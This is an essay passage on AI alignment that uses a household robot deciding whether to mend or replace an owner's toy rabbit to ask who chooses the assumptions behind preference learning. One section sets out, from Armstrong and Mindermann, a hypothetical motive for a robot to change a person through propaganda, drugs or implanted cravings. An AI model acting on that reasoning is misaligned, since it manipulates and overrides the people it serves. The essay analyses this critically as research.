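Nearly everyone also agrees that a faster route is better, other things being equal, so an engineer can check whether a driver who chose the slower road had misjudged it. Different drivers misjudge different roads, and some of their errors cancel out. But the preference for originals usually pushes people in the same direction, and no similar measure shows whether the rabbit's owner has lost anything by paying for the repair.

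Because people are competent at most things, it may be sensible for the robot to assume by default that the owner is competent here and accept the value reading. But with the same default, the robot would treat the gambler's fallacy as a value. Engineers can make an exception for the gambler because they assume he wants the money. To decide whether to make one for the rabbit's owner, they would have to know whether she values the rabbit's history.

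## Who should choose the assumptions

Suppose a social media company wants to show its users less clickbait. Its programmers collect examples, record how users engage with them, and train a neural network to find other posts with similar engagement. They then label the clearest cases, retrain the network, audit its results and fix whatever looks wrong. Armstrong, who describes this filter, thinks the method could well work. But clickbait is roughly whatever people are likely to click on and would rather not have seen, so labeling it requires judging what users really want. Labeling photos of dogs is different, because "dog" has a fairly objective definition that labelers can approximate.

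The programmers therefore put their own assumptions about people into the filter, even at steps they regard as debugging. This usually does little harm, since people make very similar assumptions about one another. Armstrong expects trouble when the filter processes unfamiliar kinds of posts, and when programmers and users disagree.

A household robot's developers would work in much the same way. An engineer reading its logs might notice that it pays every year to mend an old toy rabbit when it could get an identical one for free. She would report a bug, and a colleague would add a rule that identical objects are interchangeable. Another engineer, who still has her own childhood blanket, might read the same log and find nothing to fix, and neither engineer would realize that she had decided what owners value.

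Programmers and owners are more likely to disagree about originals than about clickbait. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence suggesting that judgments of rationality vary with culture, the person judging and even the order of the questions. This variation matters for the rabbit because people already differ over how much less a perfect copy of a painting is worth, but it hardly matters for a headline that nearly everyone regrets opening.

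Developers may also make the choice without noticing it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in, which leaves no way to ask whether a given preference reflects a value.

### Developers and owners

Someone has to give the robot a default before its first owner switches it on, and developers are in the best position to do so. They can try a default on thousands of cases, publish it, and change it when owners complain. But their choice then applies in every home at once, including the homes of people who would have chosen differently. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for not training OpenAI's models to obey or refuse according to the company's own view of what is good for society, which is that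 OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The company prefers a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This helps when the owner has told the robot to keep the rabbit, but it helps much less with the chipped mug, because she has said nothing about it.

Developers could decide the rabbit's case either way for purely technical reasons. A robot will mend the rabbit if its model has no terms for biases, but may replace it if the model has several.

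The owner has a more personal claim to choose, because she pays the fee, lives with the result, and remembers the hospital. If she makes the final choice, the robot mends the rabbit.

But her opinion of her own attachment may not be stable. She may call it foolish if the robot first asks how much she has spent on repairs, but precious if it first asks about the hospital. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people seem to form their preferences while answering, so the result depends on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their first preference was weak. Asking her to choose between the rabbits may therefore strengthen the preference the robot is trying to measure.

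It is harder for a robot to help the man with the baseball glove by letting him decide. He calls his attachment silly but might be heartbroken to lose the glove, so the robot still has to choose what counts as his decision. A four-year-old can scream for her rabbit, but few parents let a child that age decide everything she has strong feelings about.

When people's answers keep changing, that is a stronger reason to doubt the answers as evidence of what they want than to stop them from deciding. If a woman changes her mind several times about whether to move to another city, it is hard to say what she really wants, but her neighbors don't gain the right to choose for her.

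### Experts and the inner rational agent

One argument for letting experts choose starts from a cafeteria example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. The cafeteria's director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and customers tend to take what they see first, so any arrangement influences them. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should pick the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgment. To find it, she would ask what they would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A robot holding a torn rabbit is in a similar position, because leaving the seam open is also a choice.

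*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines this approach. *Preference purification*, a term the paper takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on if nothing had distorted her reasoning.

Economists have worked out ways to do this with numbers. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor estimates how far the patient misjudged probabilities and how much extra weight the patient gave to losses, removes both effects, and chooses according to the preferences that remain. An expert on originals could likewise estimate the owner's bonus *h*, attribute it to an ownership reflex and set it to zero. The robot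 would then replace the rabbit.

Infante and colleagues object that such a correction needs a standard that the choices do not provide. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money, but the median value was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers. Being told that the mug is already theirs seems a poor reason for sellers to value it more than twice as highly, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Proof that an ownership reflex raises the owner's valuation of her rabbit would leave the same question open, because people might undervalue things they do not yet own.

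They also doubt that perfect reasoning would remove such effects. They imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. His double, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but knows every published fact, calculates perfectly and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not settle which is better for him, he can take whichever catches his eye, as Joe does, without breaking any principle of reasoning.

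We could give the rabbit's owner the same powers. She would see at once that the two rabbits are equally soft and give up any belief that the stuffing contains a calming substance. She would also remember the hospital perfectly. But she could not work out from any of this whether a toy's having been there is worth a repair fee. If she still felt attached to the rabbit, she would have the self-control to ignore the feeling, but she would first have to decide that she should.

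On this view, purification treats a person as an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychologists try to explain the distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent comes to have consistent preferences. A preference learner similarly splits a person into a reward function and a planner. Infante and colleagues give a reason to doubt that every person has consistent preferences for the learner to find.

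Experts still have a large role under their critique. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more for the same electricity, because the offers can be ranked by price whatever the household thinks of them. An expert can likewise show the owner that the two rabbits are equally soft. But there is no such objective ranking for the rabbit's history. The owner's choices are also consistent, unlike the students' valuations of the mug, so an expert needs a further premise before calling those choices mistaken.

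Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could describe their corrections as *regularization*, which means adjusting untidy data to fit a useful model without claiming to have found what people truly prefer. A doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient may need such a model, but the robot can talk to the rabbit's owner.

Some experts who accept purification would still leave the decision to her. Hausman approves of using purified preferences to measure welfare, but he and the philosopher Brynn Welch object to policies that exploit people's psychological weaknesses for their own good, because such policies reduce people's control over their choices. Rational persuasion does not reduce that control, so a robot that followed their advice would explain that the duplicate is free and identical, then mend the rabbit if she still wanted it mended.

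### A public procedure

People might reasonably have a say in rules that affect them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how AI models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should act. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some parts where they did not. The company wrote that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone.

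A survey can reveal disagreements that a team of engineers would not notice among themselves. But OpenAI still decided how to respond to this one. Broad agreement with a general document is also weak evidence of what people think about an old toy. If a robot company asked people directly whether a perfect copy is as good as the original, the result could depend on which countries it sampled and the order of the questions. A majority might also vote to replace the rabbit even though none of them had been in the hospital with it.

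A public procedure seems better suited to deciding who chooses. People could agree that owners should have the last word about their own harmless belongings without agreeing on whether history gives an object value. Developers could then build the default, and experts could correct mistakes about softness. The woman would keep her rabbit under this arrangement, but other people would still be burdened by attachments they might be glad to lose, and children would still need someone to decide for them. Accepting the arrangement requires thinking that control over one's own things outweighs these drawbacks. That is also a normative assumption, but people can share it even if they disagree about whether history gives an object value.

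### A motive to take control

A robot that is sure it has found a bias has a reason to stop consulting the owner. Armstrong and Mindermann give a simple model of this in an appendix. The robot can leave the human alone, or it can change her, for example through propaganda, drugs or surgery, so that she perfectly pursues a reward function of the robot's choosing. They say the robot *overrides* her reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret.

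Suppose the robot is certain that the rabbit's owner cares only about qualities and costs. Left alone, she repairs the rabbit and gets 0.4, although the free duplicate would give her 0.5. The robot can gain her the missing 0.1 by changing her so that she accepts the duplicate. The larger it thinks the losses from her mistakes are, the more it gains by changing her. If she protests, it can attribute the protest to her bias.

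Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a robot that considers her rational may have this motive. It can look for a desire that is very easy to satisfy and give her that desire, on the small chance that satisfying it would count as giving her what she really wants. For example, suppose her life is worth 0.7 to her as it is. The robot could make her crave smooth pebbles, which it can supply so easily that her reward would be 1 if the craving counted as a genuine want. If it does not count, the time she spends on pebbles lowers her real reward to 0.698. If the robot gives the craving a 1 percent chance of counting, it expects

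0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.698 = 0.701,

which is slightly better than leaving her alone. The authors compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

Under their definition, leaving her alone is not a safe default either. If her policy is less than fully rational, a robot that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her reward function. The definition also can't separate helpful information from manipulation until someone has settled what she wants. A campaign to make her indifferent to the rabbit's past would count as manipulation on the value reading but as help on the bias reading.

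A designer could forbid certain methods, such as drugs and deception, however confident the robot is about the person's reward function. The ban would reflect a judgment about how to treat people, which the robot could not derive by maximizing the reward it has inferred.

### What the robot can do in the meantime

A robot with a torn rabbit may have to act before anyone has settled these questions. One approach is to maximize expected reward. Let *p* be the probability of the value reading. With the earlier payoffs, repair is worth 0.7 if that reading is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, while the duplicate is worth 0.5 in both cases. Repair is therefore better if

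0.4 + 0.3*p* > 0.5, or *p* > 1/3.

Her behavior cannot move *p* across that threshold, because both readings predict it equally well. A robot that starts at 30 percent will replace the rabbit, even after watching her refuse copies for twenty years, while one that starts at 40 percent will mend it. So whoever sets the starting probability decides what the robot does.

The robot could instead minimize the larger possible regret, which does not require a probability. Her regret would be 0.2 from a wrong replacement and 0.1 from a wrong repair, so the robot mends the rabbit. Treating the two readings as equally likely gives the same answer. The answer reverses when the fee rises above 0.15, half the value of the bonus. By this standard, the robot would do even better to roll a die, mending the rabbit on a four or lower and replacing it otherwise. Her expected regret would then be 0.067 on either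 reading, though few owners would want the robot to decide this way.

Minimizing regret also depends on which readings the designer lists. If the list included every possible reward function, the worst case would be terrible whatever the robot did. Kanwal and Tran discuss an even more cautious test by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function. Doing nothing always passes, so a robot that relied on this test might rarely act.

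The test is more useful when the list of readings is short. Suppose the open seam makes the rabbit worth 0.2 less on either reading. If the robot does nothing, the owner has 0.6 on the value reading and 0.3 on the bias reading. Mending the rabbit raises these to 0.7 and 0.4, so mending passes. Replacing the rabbit gives her 0.5 on either reading, which is worse than doing nothing on the value reading, so replacing fails. But if someone adds a reading on which she likes the open seam, mending may fail too.

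The robot could ask her, and it might learn that she believes copies smell of glue or that she had planned to give the rabbit away. If its designers had decided that her answer settles what it may do, the robot would have a reason to ask even if it could already predict her answer. She could then give or withhold permission even if nobody ever learned why she wants the rabbit. But the robot should not ask about every cracked cup, because an owner who has to answer fifty questions a day may begin to agree to anything.

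The robot can also prefer steps it can undo. If it mends the rabbit and the owner later decides she would be just as happy with a copy, she has lost only the fee. But if she turns out to care about the rabbit's past after the robot has burned it, the loss is permanent, because no replacement will have gone to the hospital with her. When even a small repair seems too expensive, the robot could give her a copy and, with her agreement, keep the original in a drawer.

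Watching the owner for longer would not help, so keeping the options open by using the drawer is worthwhile only if something else might change. The owner might revise a mistaken belief or simply change her mind, or the developers might adopt a different assumption. With a fee of 0.1, a designer who is unsure what to assume has good reason to make the robot mend the rabbit and tell the owner that a free copy exists. At a fee of 0.25, the drawer looks better.

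### Recording reasons and limiting influence

Several researchers think that preference learners have trouble with such cases because the learners record too little information. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a preference ranking can show what someone chose but not why. A person who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which would represent people's reasons and how their values support one another.

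A robot with such a model could record that the owner keeps the rabbit because it was with her in the hospital, and infer that she would probably accept a replacement for a mug with no particular history. It could not infer this from a ranking that put the old rabbit above the new one.

The model would still need a rule for deciding which reasons express a value. Edelman and colleagues want it to distinguish what most people would recognize as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. Most people would probably see a legitimate value in a woman's loyalty to a toy that comforted her in the hospital, but they might disagree about a man who keeps every mug he has ever owned. The proposal at least lets other people see and dispute this judgment. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

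Kanwal and Tran are more concerned with how machines change what people want. They argue that an AI system inevitably influences preferences, and that developers should therefore govern this influence. They would let a system try to improve a person's well-being only within limits. One limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from momentary wants to lasting values. Another requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

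The second limit would count against a robot that burned the rabbit and left the owner grieving. It might do less to stop a robot that spent ten years gently teaching her that the past doesn't matter and then burned the rabbit with her approval. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation, which could rule this out. But someone still has to decide how much influence is too much, and whether the owner was a better judge before those ten years or after them.

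### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the document now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation and says that being faithful requires understanding what people intend and value, not just following their instructions literally.

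Trying to understand what people value could easily turn into deciding it for them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, presents new text in which OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own and risks paternalism. The model may consider how a user would respond to information or further thought, and it may mention, for instance, that she could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

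A robot that followed this guidance could tell the rabbit's owner that the copy is identical and free, and that she might be just as happy with it. It could not replace the rabbit against her wishes, even if it expected her to agree after a year's reflection. In effect, OpenAI lets the owner decide without first settling whether her preference is a value or a bias.

thezvi also discusses a user who tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a lava cake, the model should remind him of the rule, and order the cake if he says he wants it anyway. The man with the glove could use the same arrangement to stop himself from paying for new laces, but he could cancel it whenever he felt sentimental. thezvi thinks that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. OpenAI's rule favors the later self, which is another assumption about which of a person's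 conflicting wishes should count.

Users also cannot decide everything. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within the remaining room. If a robot company built its product on such a model and told the model to treat identical objects as interchangeable, that instruction might restrict what an owner could ask for. Anthropic publishes a similar document, a "constitution" for its Claude models, which thezvi describes as relying more on character and virtue than on rules of action.

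OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, but one of the text's examples would help with the chipped mug. Infobae reports that when a user compares job offers, the model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her that assumption and lets her correct it. Similarly, the robot could glue the mug and tell the owner that it did so because she had kept the rabbit. She could then correct the robot's assumption, for example by explaining that the mug came free with a tank of gas.
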